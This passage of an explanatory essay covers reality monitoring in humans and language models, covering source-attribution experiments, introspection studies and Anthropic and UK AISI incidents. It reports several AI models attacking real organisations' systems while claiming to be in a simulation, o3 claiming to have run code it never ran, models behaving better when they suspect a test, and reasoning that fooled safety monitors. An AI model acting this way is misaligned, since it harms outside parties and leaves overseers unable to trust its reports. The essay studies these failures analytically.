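| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | only imagined |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | nothing there |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | real |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | only imagined |

A stimulus of strength 0.5 is too faint to notice alone, but matching imagery raises the signal above the threshold. Imagery at right angles to the stimulus doesn't add to it. The model therefore predicts that people will more often judge a grating real when it matches what they imagine, and that those who judge it real will report more vivid imagery, because they can't tell how much of the signal they imagined.

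Both predictions held. Participants judged the grating real 41 per cent of the time when it matched and 25 per cent when it didn't. In the matching group, those who called it real rated their imagery at 3.12 on average, compared with 2.16 for those who thought they had imagined it.

Perhaps some of them were rating the real grating by mistake. Dijkstra and Fleming therefore repeated the experiment with 339 new participants and showed no grating. Those who wrongly believed they had seen one still reported more vivid imagery than the others (2.80 against 2.29). The difference was smaller, but this time participants had only their imagery to rate.

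The model also predicts random variation in the signal, which is why the matching grating didn't convince everyone. It fits Perky's result if her pictures were faint enough to leave the sum below the threshold, as in the last row of the table. It doesn't explain why imagining would ever make people miss a picture they would otherwise have seen, which is what many researchers mean by the Perky effect. Dijkstra and Fleming point out that reports of that effect declined, and eventually reversed, as experiments with many trials became normal.

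Their brain-imaging evidence is weaker. The same regions, including part of the prefrontal cortex, responded to the vividness of imagery and to the visibility of real pictures. But a classifier trained on one predicted the other correctly only 52 or 53 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* reports that people can't use how sure they feel to tell the two apart either. In one of its experiments, 102 people were again more likely to report a grating when they were imagining the same one.

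The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau has proposed that a monitor of roughly this kind makes perception conscious. On his view, the visual system can process a signal without the person experiencing anything. Experience arises when a further mechanism classifies the signal as a reliable reflection of the world at that moment, rather than noise or imagination. If he is right, a machine's chance of being conscious depends more on whether it monitors its own sensory signals in this way than on how well it recognizes objects, and engineers could in principle build such a monitor. Some AI systems already contain one network that generates images and another that learns to tell them from real ones, but few people think these systems see anything. A defender can reply that the second network classifies finished pictures, not the state of its own perceptual system. The theory also has to account for the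 fact that people are conscious of what they imagine, so the monitor must do more than let the real signals through.

### Six models and their own words

For a language model, the nearest equivalent of reality monitoring is telling which words in the conversation so far came from the user and which the model wrote. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested six open models on this in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, with a task much like the one about Laurel and Hardy. The models were two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, each in two versions, and two of Meta's Llama models.

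In half the trials, the model received a pair of words and copied the second. In the other half, it received only the first word and generated the second. It also rated how closely the words were related, then classified the second word as "external" or "internal" and rated its confidence from 1 to 6. The words came from the same kind of lists that make people recall "sleep".

When the question followed each pair immediately, all six models identified their own words every time. This was fairly easy because the word was only a few lines back. Some models also attributed too many words to themselves. In one arrangement, the smaller standard Gemma correctly attributed only 47.9 per cent of the words it had received, about the rate expected from guessing.

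Some of these errors began before the model was asked where a word came from. When all the instructions came in one message, this Gemma model replaced 63.2 per cent of the supplied words with words of its own instead of copying them. If it then called such a word internal, it was arguably right. When the steps came in separate messages, it copied far more words correctly, but its accuracy in judging the source of those correctly copied words fell from 100 to 53.5 per cent.

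In the second experiment, the models worked through ten or twenty pairs before the first source question, so that each word was some way back in the conversation. In half the runs, they were also told after each answer whether it was right.

| Condition | Supplied words attributed correctly | Own words attributed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Delay, no feedback | 76.34% | 38.46% |
| Delay, with feedback | 56.50% | 56.68% |

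The top row's scores, 76.34 for what the user had told the models and 38.46 for what the models had written, could reflect a bias toward answering "external". There were only two possible answers, and the scores average 57.4, not far above the 50 expected from guessing. A model that ignored the words and answered "external" seven times in ten would score 70 and 30. One Gemma model came close to this, calling every one of its own words external in 376 of 400 runs. Ranjan and colleagues interpret the gap partly as better tracking of what the user said, which they connect with the idea that outside events leave richer sensory and contextual features in memory.

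To separate bias from real discrimination, psychologists use a measure called *d*′ ("d-prime"):

*d*′ = *z*(own words called own) − *z*(supplied words called own)

The two quantities in brackets are proportions, which *z* converts into positions on a bell curve. A model scores 0 if it answers "own" at the same rate for both kinds of word, whatever that rate is. Without feedback, most of the models scored close to 0, so most of the advantage for supplied words came from a tendency to answer "external".

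Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, was an exception. It scored 2.01 after ten pairs and 1.62 after twenty. A model with no bias towards either answer would score 2 if it got about 84 per cent of each kind right. So even a language model that was already more than a year old could do the task fairly well.

Feedback brought the averages for the two kinds of word together, but its effect varied between models. Llama 3.3 improved to 2.28 with ten pairs. The smaller standard Gemma fell to −0.95 because it systematically reversed the answers. That score is more informative than 0, since anyone who knew about the reversal could correct for it. Feedback also made the models worse at copying the words they received.

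The models' confidence was almost useless as a guide to whether their answers were correct. When the question came immediately, they gave somewhat higher ratings to correct answers. After the delay, confidence ratings for right and wrong answers within the same run differed by an average of only 0.001 points on the six-point scale. This average combines two small, opposite effects. Correct answers were rated 0.06 points higher than wrong ones without feedback, and 0.06 points lower with it. Confidence depended most on which model was answering.

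Like people, the models lean towards "external", but the reasons may well be different. A person who has forgotten producing "Hardy" can consult only her memory. In this experiment, the earlier messages stayed in the context because they were part of the same conversation, so a model that answered wrongly had, at least in principle, the full record and failed to use it. The study doesn't completely rule out the possibility that some of the record was lost, because Ranjan and colleagues left the context length at the software's default. If that was too short for a long run, the software would have dropped the earliest pairs.

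Ranjan and colleagues tested no frontier models. They published in July 2026, but all six models date from late 2024 or the first half of 2025, and leading companies have since released far more capable ones. The researchers suggest that performance depends on the number of weights a model uses at each step, not its total size, because Llama 4, the largest of the six, uses only part of its network for each token and did no better than smaller models. This is a guess, since the study included only one such model. The findings are best read as evidence that a model can pass an immediate test of source and fail a delayed one, which is a good reason to run the delayed test on newer systems.

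### Putting words in a model's mouth

A model could use its internal states as well as the text to decide which words it wrote. Developers can test this by *prefilling*, or writing part of the model's reply for it. Those words then appear in the context as the model's own, so the text doesn't help the model detect the substitution.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic showed Claude models a sentence and asked which word came to mind. He forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asked in the next message whether the model had said it on purpose or by accident. The model typically replied that it was an accident.

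The model could do this in two ways. It could reread the sentence and infer that something went wrong because "bread" is an unlikely response, as a person could with a stranger's transcript. Or it could consult its activations from just before the reply, which contain information about what it was going to say. Only the second method is anything like remembering an intention.

To find out which, Lindsey changed the model's earlier activations. He first recorded its activations as it was about to respond to a request such as "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average for other words, which left a list of numbers representing bread. He added these numbers to the activations at the sentence before the forced reply and asked the same question again.

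Claude Opus 4.1 now tended to accept the word as intentional. It invented reasons why bread had come to mind, though in one case it rejected its own explanation as too strange. Adding a different word's numbers didn't have the same effect, and neither did adding the right numbers after the forced reply, when the model was reading the question about it. So its answer depended partly on its state before the word appeared, not just on having bread in mind when asked.

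Lindsey tested 50 combinations of sentence and word. The drop in disowned replies was significant only when he changed layers in a range slightly past the middle of the model. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest drops, and many of the other Claude models showed smaller ones.

In a related experiment, Lindsey told the model that he might inject a thought, injected one of 50 concepts, and asked whether it noticed anything. With the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 both detected the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. It had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so that it couldn't infer the injection from its own output. In 100 trials with no injection, none of the standard models claimed to notice one.

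Lindsey also tested whether a model could keep an injected thought apart from what it was reading. He injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to name the word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence exactly. All the models did both tasks well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. This is closer to the problem of Perky's volunteers, who had an image and an input at the same time. But the result is fragile, because performance fell substantially in the Opus models when Lindsey removed the words "Answer immediately" from the request.

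These experiments are much better evidence than a model's unaided testimony, because they directly test whether its reports are grounded in its internal states. But a more modest interpretation is possible. By adding bread to the model's representation of the sentence, Lindsey may have made the sentence seem to be partly about bread. The model could then judge that "bread" was a reasonable response without consulting any intention. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, so the injection hadn't erased the words, but it may still have changed how the model interpreted them.

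Finding a word unexpected is also different from knowing that somebody else wrote it. If a developer prefilled the word that the model was about to say, this mechanism would not detect it. In ordinary use, the software sometimes picks an unlikely token, and the model might deny writing it even though nobody interfered. People make a similar mistake when they don't remember the effort of coming up with a word and take that as proof that someone else supplied it.

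Lindsey stresses that the setting is unnatural and that the mechanisms may be shallow and specialized. Disowning words depended on different layers than detecting injected thoughts did, so a model could have one ability without the other. Anthropic also trains its models to resist prefilling, which users sometimes exploit to get around refusals. That training could partly explain the models' readiness to call a word an accident.

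### Actions that never happened

An agent can also be wrong about what it did. Suppose a householder asks whether the back door is locked, and her agent replies, "I checked the sensor, and it is." If the agent never queried the sensor, the door may still be locked, but her reason for believing so is the agent's false claim that it checked.

In April 2025 the research laboratory Transluce described this kind of behaviour in a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The model had no tool for running code in these conversations, yet it often claimed to have run code, sometimes on its own laptop outside the chat. When users challenged the claim, it frequently invented more details to defend it. In one exchange, it gave a large number that it claimed to have tested and found to be prime. After the user showed that the number wasn't prime, it blamed an error in copying the result.

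This resembles what psychologists call confabulation, except that nobody has shown whether a model can be sincere. Transluce suggested several causes, including that training may reward an answer that looks right without checking how the model got it. Another is that people who write about code often say they ran it, so the same claim is a likely continuation of the text.

Another suggested cause is that models lose access to their earlier reasoning. OpenAI's reasoning models wrote out private reasoning before each answer, and the software removed it from the context before the next message. A user who asked "How did you get that number?" was therefore asking about work that the model could no longer read. The models that Ranjan and colleagues tested at least still had their earlier words in context. An honest answer would have been that the model couldn't tell, but such a question can prompt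 a model to make up an explanation.

Later figures from OpenAI suggest that the problem can be reduced. In August 2025, the company reported that its monitor had flagged 4.8 per cent of o3's responses as deceptive in conversations representative of ordinary use, and 2.1 per cent for the reasoning version of GPT-5. Besides invented actions, the category includes things like made-up facts and answers more confident than the reasoning behind them. Because the monitor read the models' written reasoning, it could more easily catch a model that wrote "I can't run this" and then claimed that it had than one that made the same false claim with nothing in its reasoning to contradict it.

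## Taking a real situation for a simulated one

An agent can be wrong about where it is as well as what it did. During security tests in 2026, Anthropic told several Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access and asked them to break into practice targets. A configuration error had left internet access on, and the models entered the systems of real organizations.

Some of the models wrote while working that their whole environment was simulated. That claim could have been a belief, a premise adopted to get the task done, or an excuse. The difference matters in practice because better information will correct a false belief, but a model using the claim as an excuse can find another.

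Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) attributed the incidents mainly to the models' "false belief" that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which the models themselves do not act as intended. The exception was Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognized that its target was real and continued.

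In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and withdrew its strong claims about belief, conceding that it had based them only on what Claude said it believed. It now described the faults as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when this could cause harm. The worst case was Claude Mythos 5.

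### Three readings of the same claim

Mythos 5 may have weighed the evidence badly and sincerely believed that its surroundings were simulated. Or it may have adopted the claim as a convenient supposition because the task could not continue without it. Strictly, this would be acceptance for one task, since the model acted on the claim, but Mythos 5 presented the simulation as a conclusion and not as a working premise.

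Or the model may have been indifferent, in which case it would have done the same whatever it took the target to be, and the claim was only an excuse.

| Reading | Signs that the target is real | A plain statement that it is real | Questions about harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased belief | It explains them away, but if they change its mind, its actions change too | It stops | It gives the same answer whoever is reading |
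| Convenient supposition | It discounts them while the task depends on the premise | It stops, or looks for another premise | It may admit things that it ignores while working |
| Indifference | They change its words at most | It continues | Its answers have no bearing on what it does |

### What Mythos 5 made of the evidence

Anthropic's researchers took the outputs that Mythos 5 received during its run and showed each one separately to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged 79 per cent of them to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly recognized such evidence as real in only three cases, about 1 per cent of its actions. It treated 72 per cent of the outputs as part of a simulation and did not address whether the other 27 per cent were real.

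Mythos 5 could therefore recognize the signs. But the comparison probably exaggerates its bias, because the researchers asked the copies a question that the model in the run had to raise for itself. The copies also lacked the earlier context, which included the organizers' statement that there was no internet access. That statement gave the model in the run a reason to expect realistic props.

That reason can be strong at first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts 99 per cent sure that it is in a simulation, then sees an output 20 times as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. The odds that the situation is real rise from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of only about 17 per cent. A second independent output of the same kind raises it to 80 per cent, and a third to almost 99 per cent. If the outputs were independent, trust in the organizers could explain a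 few early mistakes but not hundreds of later ones.

However, a simulation good enough to fake one security certificate could probably fake them all, so the certificates aren't fully independent evidence. Mythos 5 reasoned in roughly this way when it called its surroundings "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". But a very good simulation and the real internet look alike from the inside, so a careful agent would look for a test that could tell them apart, and Mythos 5 never ran one systematically.

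The model's answers to questions are harder to defend. The researchers cut off the record of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to its plan, about 88 per cent of the answers acknowledged that they might. By action 250 of nearly 1,900, the share had dropped to about 15 per cent, even though the model kept encountering evidence that the internet was real.

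The figure fell to almost nothing after the software first *compacted* the context, replacing a long record with a summary. It rose again to about 40 per cent after the second compaction. These swings suggest that the model's answers depended on what was in its context rather than on a settled belief.

### When the words changed and the actions didn't

To test whether Mythos 5's belief about the system guided its actions, the researchers returned to the point where it was about to commit to its plan, added signs that the system was real, and ran the model again many times. Statements that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. The model went outside its permitted environment in about 45 per cent of runs, with or without the added signs. In one run it noted that it was looking at the real thing "or a very complete simulation" and proceeded anyway.

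This counts against the belief explanation and fits indifference better, but a model can say that something "might be real" without taking the danger seriously. When the researchers added a question about real-world impact at the end of such runs, the signs of reality raised acknowledgements only from 10 to 17 per cent, and the margins of error overlapped. So the signs may have changed what the model said about the internet without much changing its view of whether anyone could get hurt.

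Further questioning produced better evidence that the claim was convenient. When Mythos 5 admitted a small chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56 per cent of cases and declared the environment certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7 per cent. In one exchange, it first put the chance that the target was real at 5 per cent. After the questioner pointed out that it had said it would not take this step against a real target, the model lowered its estimate to 1 or 2 per cent, although it had learned nothing new about the target.

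The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. It did so in 27 per cent of its answers, compared with 13 per cent for an ordinary question. Anthropic doesn't consider this a large effect, but a model reporting a sincere belief should give the same answer whoever is reading.

Another test showed that Mythos 5 was not indifferent to whether its target was real. The researchers added one line to an output, stating that the machine on the other end was live on the public internet and not a replica. Mythos 5 then never continued by its original route, whereas an indifferent model would have. However, in 22 per cent of these runs it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan. It seems to have needed some reason to call the target simulated, but to have accepted very poor ones.

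Convenient supposition therefore fits Mythos 5 best, though calling it convenient doesn't mean the model deliberately lied. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. People can also persuade themselves of what they need to believe without noticing.

All three readings assume that the model was in some state that lasted through the run, but another experiment makes this doubtful. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the machines named in the task were in bounds. When the reminder was the last thing in the context, the model stopped 90 per cent of the time. When one turn of the model's own activity followed the reminder, it stopped 55 per cent of the time, and when three turns followed, 40 per cent. A person who has just learned a rule doesn't usually forget it after three steps. Anthropic calls this pattern a "momentum effect" and suspects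 that it also contributed to the biased reading of evidence.

### Looking for unspoken doubts

A model that only went along with the claim might still internally represent the target as real. Anthropic looked for this with a natural language autoencoder, which describes a model's activations in words, whereas a truth probe gives only a score. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions in the run. At 44 of these (19 per cent), the autoencoder's description indicated that something was real, although the surrounding text expressed no doubt.

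Another tool measures how closely the activations resemble those that usually come before a particular word. It found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar control text.

These are small hints of doubt, and the first tool can make things up. It also described some of the model's answers as building a justification for continuing, but Anthropic points out that a sincere argument for continuing would fit the same description. Anthropic regards the internal evidence as inconclusive on its own.

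### Real, but in bounds

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. The practice target in its exercise was a fictional company, but it found a real one with almost the same name and didn't call it simulated. When the researchers asked at various points, it said 89 per cent of the time that the company was real, but it also said 75 per cent of the time that it was authorized to enter the company's systems. It usually assumed that the company had some arrangement with the organizers.

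The researchers then changed the evidence on each point separately. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years barely reduced how often the model acted against it, from 69 to 67 per cent of reruns, since the model already took the company to be real. A notice on the company's system that access was forbidden reduced the rate to 23 per cent, and nearly all of that was just reading. A firm note from the operator reduced it to zero.

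The claim "I am allowed to do this" therefore functioned much as a belief should, since it guided the model's actions and the model dropped it when faced with contrary evidence. But the model had hardly any basis for it. It questioned its authorization in only 1.5 per cent of reruns, and when the researchers asked who had granted that authorization, it conceded every time that nobody had given it permission for a real company's systems. Opus 4.7 was reckless, and it could have been reckless in this way without any confusion about what was real.

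In another incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 never described its environment as simulated, but in 87 per cent of its reasoning passages it treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise. It had tried to abandon the task after breaking its own practice target, but a software fault prevented it from doing so. Anthropic has examined this case in less depth.

### The model that tested the question

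The remaining model, an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its practice target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It reached the internet while searching for the target, then used about 50,000 tokens to investigate whether what it had found was real. It concluded that it was inside a complete replica of the internet.

The conclusion was wrong, but the model had considered evidence for both answers. It labelled 31 per cent of its observations as signs of a real system, 38 per cent as signs of a simulation and 24 per cent as ambiguous. Some of the evidence really was mixed, since a few replies came back implausibly fast. But a fresh copy of the model labelled 66 per cent of the same observations as signs of a real system. When the researchers reran the investigation, the model reached the wrong answer in three out of four runs.

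Much later, the model recognized the name of a real company, declared the company out of bounds and stopped. In July, Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign that more advanced models might respond better. The reruns weakened that interpretation, because the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of them. It never did so when the researchers replaced the name with a fictional one. It backed off every time when they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, but never when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated.

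The model's conclusion about whether the situation was real thus controlled what it did, which is the strongest support for the belief reading in any of the incidents. The problem was getting it to draw the right conclusion. When asked about its bias, the model conceded the point at least partly in every answer, and in 28 per cent of answers it changed its verdict to "real". The question was leading, though, because it told the model that it had accepted signs of a simulation and explained away signs of reality.

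The goal of finishing the task seems to have influenced even this model's judgement. When the researchers showed it only unmistakable evidence that its targets were real, it left them alone but always began searching for simulated ones. When they said it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it always quit within four turns of losing its target.

Training results support the same conclusion. Anthropic compared two versions of Mythos 5 trained from the same half-trained model. One received more training on tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, including impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, it averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released version. If learning when to give up makes a model's reasoning less biased, some of the bias probably comes from pressure to succeed rather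 than from an inability to recognize what is real.

### A second incident, with the internet left on

Mythos 5 overstepped its limits again in July, during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization. In these tests the internet access was deliberate. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst one, it tried and failed to tamper with a software project run by people unconnected to the test.

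In its August technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, AISI said it was uncertain how far the model recognized that it was acting against real people. iTnews, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, quotes reasoning in which the model decided that the website hosting the project was probably "genuinely real". The model apparently still took the project's developers for part of the exercise, and this narrower belief could have let it continue after it accepted that the website was real.

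Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, tested how much evidence it would take to stop the model. They compacted the record just before the harmful step and edited the summary to suggest or state that the person in charge of the project was a real outsider. For each edited summary, they let the model continue in a simulated copy of the situation and separately asked it whether continuing would harm a real person.

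After about four edits, most of the model's answers said that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But it still attacked in every run, even after 16 edits. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. An instruction therefore had far more effect than any number of facts about the person, which is hard to reconcile with the belief reading. Anthropic's single line about a live machine had stopped the original plan, but that line was in the latest output, while the edits were in a summary that more activity would soon follow. The momentum effect may explain the different results.

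A model that answers one way and acts another isn't necessarily insincere, because a question about harm brings up something it might never have considered while working. Among the models that attacked, the share of attacking runs with any explicit reasoning about harm ranged from 11 to 57 per cent. In the rest, the model may have had the information it needed to see the danger but never used it. Van Leeuwen's standard is that a factual belief guides action wherever it is relevant. By that standard, Mythos 5 then fully believed neither that the person was real nor that the person was simulated.

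Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of argument that they judged clearly invalid. One was that an AI must be running the project because it contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers use such assistants too. Mythos 5 used invalid arguments more than any other model tested. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found, from any model, supported the conclusion that the person was simulated. Carelessness alone would have produced some errors in the other direction. But a strong, honest expectation of being in a simulation could produce one-sided errors, so this result is clearer evidence of bias than of a motive.

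Other models had similar problems to a lesser degree. Six of the seven models in this experiment, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, while three other models each did so in 0 to 13 per cent.

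### How far to trust the methods

Every method in these studies has a weakness. A model's written reasoning can leave things out, and its answers vary with the wording of the questions. Reruns start from a record that already contains bad behaviour, which the model may continue. Other language models did most of the grading, so comparisons between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage.

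Anthropic trusts the written reasoning and the answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That ranking is questionable when the dispute is about whether the model's statements express its beliefs, and taking them at face value was the mistake in July. The reruns are less familiar, but they at least measure what the model does.

A model's stated beliefs can also mislead automatic monitors. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the situation as unreal. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed.

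Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the incidents in Anthropic's own tests for an initial eight weeks. Separately from this investigation, METR has reviewed part of Anthropic's August report on the risks of its models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from that report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call relatively lightweight. When AISI published its findings on 23 October, it was also sharing its transcripts with METR for an independent review. An outside check would be valuable because Anthropic was investigating its own product and AISI its own test, and the two shared and discussed their findings.

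### Suspecting a test

The incidents happened in tests, but a model in ordinary use can also suspect that a real situation is a test. Järviniemi and colleagues note that some models say they are in a simulation even after their developers have released them for real work. The term "awareness of evaluation" usually covers two different suspicions, which can have opposite effects on behaviour. A model that suspects nothing around it is real has less reason to be careful, while a model that suspects someone is judging its conduct has more.

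Models seem more likely to take harmful actions when they suspect that nothing is real. Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents and counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action. The rate was 82 per cent for Mythos 5, 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In every such run, the model had said that the situation was fake in some way. In 76 per cent of the harmful Mythos 5 runs, the model treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24 per cent, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors.

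We can't tell from this pattern whether the model believes the situation is fake or only says so as an excuse. The claim would appear in every harmful run if the model had to believe it before acting, or if the model always gave it as an excuse. In this case, the claim was also correct.

Models seem to behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Claude Opus 5.5 carried out no attacks in AISI's replays. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because its reasoning showed more awareness that it might be in a test of its alignment, and models that notice this generally don't attack. They report that such awareness has increased in Anthropic's more recent models. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognized simulations too often for them to be confident in the results. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is therefore only weak evidence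 of how it will behave when it doesn't suspect one.

They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says that it is in a simulation. The incidents are a strong reason to do so, because Mythos 5 claimed to be in a simulation when it was not, and acted on that claim. If a model could reliably tell a simulation from the real world, what it did in a simulation might not matter much.

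Training may encourage this mistake. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suspects that this inclines its models to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that the website or application was fake. In one episode, it used a colleague's credit card without clear permission, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. It was right about the sandbox, so it could not have learned from that episode that the same reasoning would be dangerous with a real card.

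## Storing the category with the content

Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated, and its later steps relied on the claim as if it were established. Its context contained the claim but no separate record of whether it was a finding or an assumption. Since the 1970s, engineers have built programs that keep such records.

### Conclusions that carry their assumptions

A truth maintenance system records the justification for each conclusion reached by another program, the problem solver. *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes how a program can use these records to find the assumptions behind any belief and update its beliefs when it gives up an assumption. Every item in the system is either "in" (believed) or "out" (not believed). A justification can require some items to be in and others to be out, so a program can conclude that a shop is open as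 long as "the shop is closed" is out. When a contradiction appears, the system traces the justifications back to the assumptions that caused it and drops one of them.

de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, objected that such a system can only hold one consistent set of beliefs at a time. If two assumptions conflict, it has to work with one or the other, which makes it hard to compare two equally plausible solutions. His alternative gives each conclusion a *label*, a list of the sets of assumptions that are enough to derive it. The database as a whole no longer has to be consistent, because the labels show which conclusions belong together.

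Suppose a battery powers a lamp through one wire and a bell through another, and we know that the bulb and the bell work. The program assumes that the battery is charged (B), that the lamp's wire is sound (W) and that the bell's wire is sound (V). It also assumes that the ceiling light, which runs on mains electricity, works (M). The label for "the lamp lights" contains {B, W}, the assumptions it rests on. Then someone switches on the lamp and it stays dark. The system records {B, W} as a *nogood*, a set of assumptions that can't all be true, and removes it from every label.

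| Conclusion | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|
| The battery supplies 9 volts | {B} | {B} |
| Current reaches the lamp | {B, W} | none |
| The lamp lights | {B, W} | none |
| The bell can ring | {B, V} | {B, V} |
| There is light to read by | {B, W} or {M} | {M} |

The program withdraws everything that needed both B and W and changes nothing else. It hasn't determined whether the battery or the wire is at fault, so it can still work out what would follow from each. An empty label means that the program has lost its reason to believe that current reaches the lamp, not that it believes current doesn't reach it.

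Now someone presses the bell and it rings. Since the bell can't ring without the battery, the system no longer needs to assume B. B and W can't both be true, so it rules out W, and the lamp's wire must be broken. De Kleer had worked on an earlier program, LOCAL, that found faults in electronic circuits in a similar way. It assumed that each component worked, predicted what the circuit should do, and used the failed predictions to narrow the fault down to a few components.

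To find out whether a conclusion holds under a given set of assumptions, the system only has to check whether any set in the conclusion's label is a subset of those assumptions. This saves a great deal of work, because *n* assumptions can be combined in 2<sup>*n*</sup> ways, which is more than a billion for 30 assumptions. Labels can still become very long in difficult problems.

Labelling a conclusion with its assumptions also has the same effect as discharging those assumptions in logic. The label {B, W} on "the lamp lights" amounts to the conditional "if the battery is charged and the wire is sound, the lamp lights". The program can keep this conditional among its beliefs even after it detects that the lamp is dark.

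But the system treats a conclusion such as "the lamp lights" as a bare symbol, without interpreting it, and relies on the problem solver to report every inference correctly. If the problem solver omits the fact that the lamp needs a wire, the label will leave out W and the system will attribute the failure to the battery. Doyle later pointed out that, contrary to what some people thought, his own system did not keep beliefs consistent in any important sense. It only kept them acceptable in light of the justifications it had been given.

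Philosophers also disagree about whether reasons need to be kept at all. On the *foundations* view, a rational agent holds a belief only as long as it has a satisfactory reason for it. On the *coherence* view, a belief's origin doesn't matter as long as the belief fits with the agent's other beliefs. Truth maintenance follows the foundations view. People often can't, because they forget where they learned things, and a language model's weights don't contain a list of reasons either. Both look more rational on the coherence view. But if reasons aren't kept, nobody can find everything that came from a source that turns out to be unreliable.

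### Statements that hold only in a context

Labels keep track of assumptions, but a program may also need to store whole bodies of claims that are true only in a story, a theory or a period of history. The computer scientist John McCarthy proposed treating contexts as objects that a program can reason about. The basic formula of *Notes on Formalizing Context* is

ist(*c*, *p*)

which asserts that the proposition *p* is true in the context *c*. For example, a program can store "Holmes is a detective" in the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories and "Holmes is a Supreme Court Justice" in the context of US legal history. In legal history, the maiden name of Holmes's mother is Jackson. In the stories it has no value at all, because Conan Doyle never gave her one. The program can store both Holmeses without a contradiction.

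The whole formula is a statement in some outer context. For example, "in the stories, Holmes is a detective" is a true statement about the real world, which contains the stories. *Notes on Formalized Contexts* (McCarthy, 1986) starts from the premise that no context is absolutely general, so even the one a program uses for real life may need a wider one around it. McCarthy also thought of entering and leaving a context as a generalization of making and discharging an assumption.

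A program that keeps contexts separate still has to use what it has stored about London to follow a story set there. McCarthy and Buvac (1997), in *Formalizing Context (Expanded Notes)*, describe *lifting formulas*, which relate what is true in one context to what is true in another. A simple lifting formula might apply every law of nature that holds in the outer context to the Holmes stories. A similar formula for stories with magic would need exceptions.

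In *Context as a Spurious Concept*, Hirst objects that McCarthy and Buvač never define contexts and simply assume they are containers that hold propositions and that reasoners can enter and leave. The objection is strong for conversation. When a friend says "he'd have solved it by now", no label shows whether she is talking about the detective, the judge or her brother. The objection is weaker for a database, where the containers exist because an engineer has already done the difficult part of deciding which story each statement belongs to.

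### Elected in 1868

The philosopher William Rapaport and the computer scientist Stuart Shapiro applied a similar idea to a program that reads stories. *Predication, fiction, and artificial intelligence* describes their system, SNePS, which stores propositions in a network. The system marks what is true in a story with a "story operator" and has rules that let propositions "migrate" into and out of story spaces.

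Most of what is true in a story is never stated. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out that readers can assume Sherlock Holmes doesn't have a third nostril, although Conan Doyle never says so. Readers fill in such facts from what they know about the real world. According to *Standpoints on Fiction*, people assume that ordinary physical laws hold in realistic fiction, but theorists disagree about whether real individuals exist in a story that doesn't mention them, such as Queen Victoria in *Jane Eyre*.

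Rapaport and Shapiro's program borrows everything by default and gives back what doesn't fit. In one demonstration, they gave it six beliefs about the real world:

1. Anyone assassinated in a year is dead in that year.
2. Anyone who is dead stays dead.
3. Anyone elected in a year is not dead in that year.
4. 1865 came before 1868.
5. Lincoln was elected in 1860.
6. Lincoln was assassinated in 1865.

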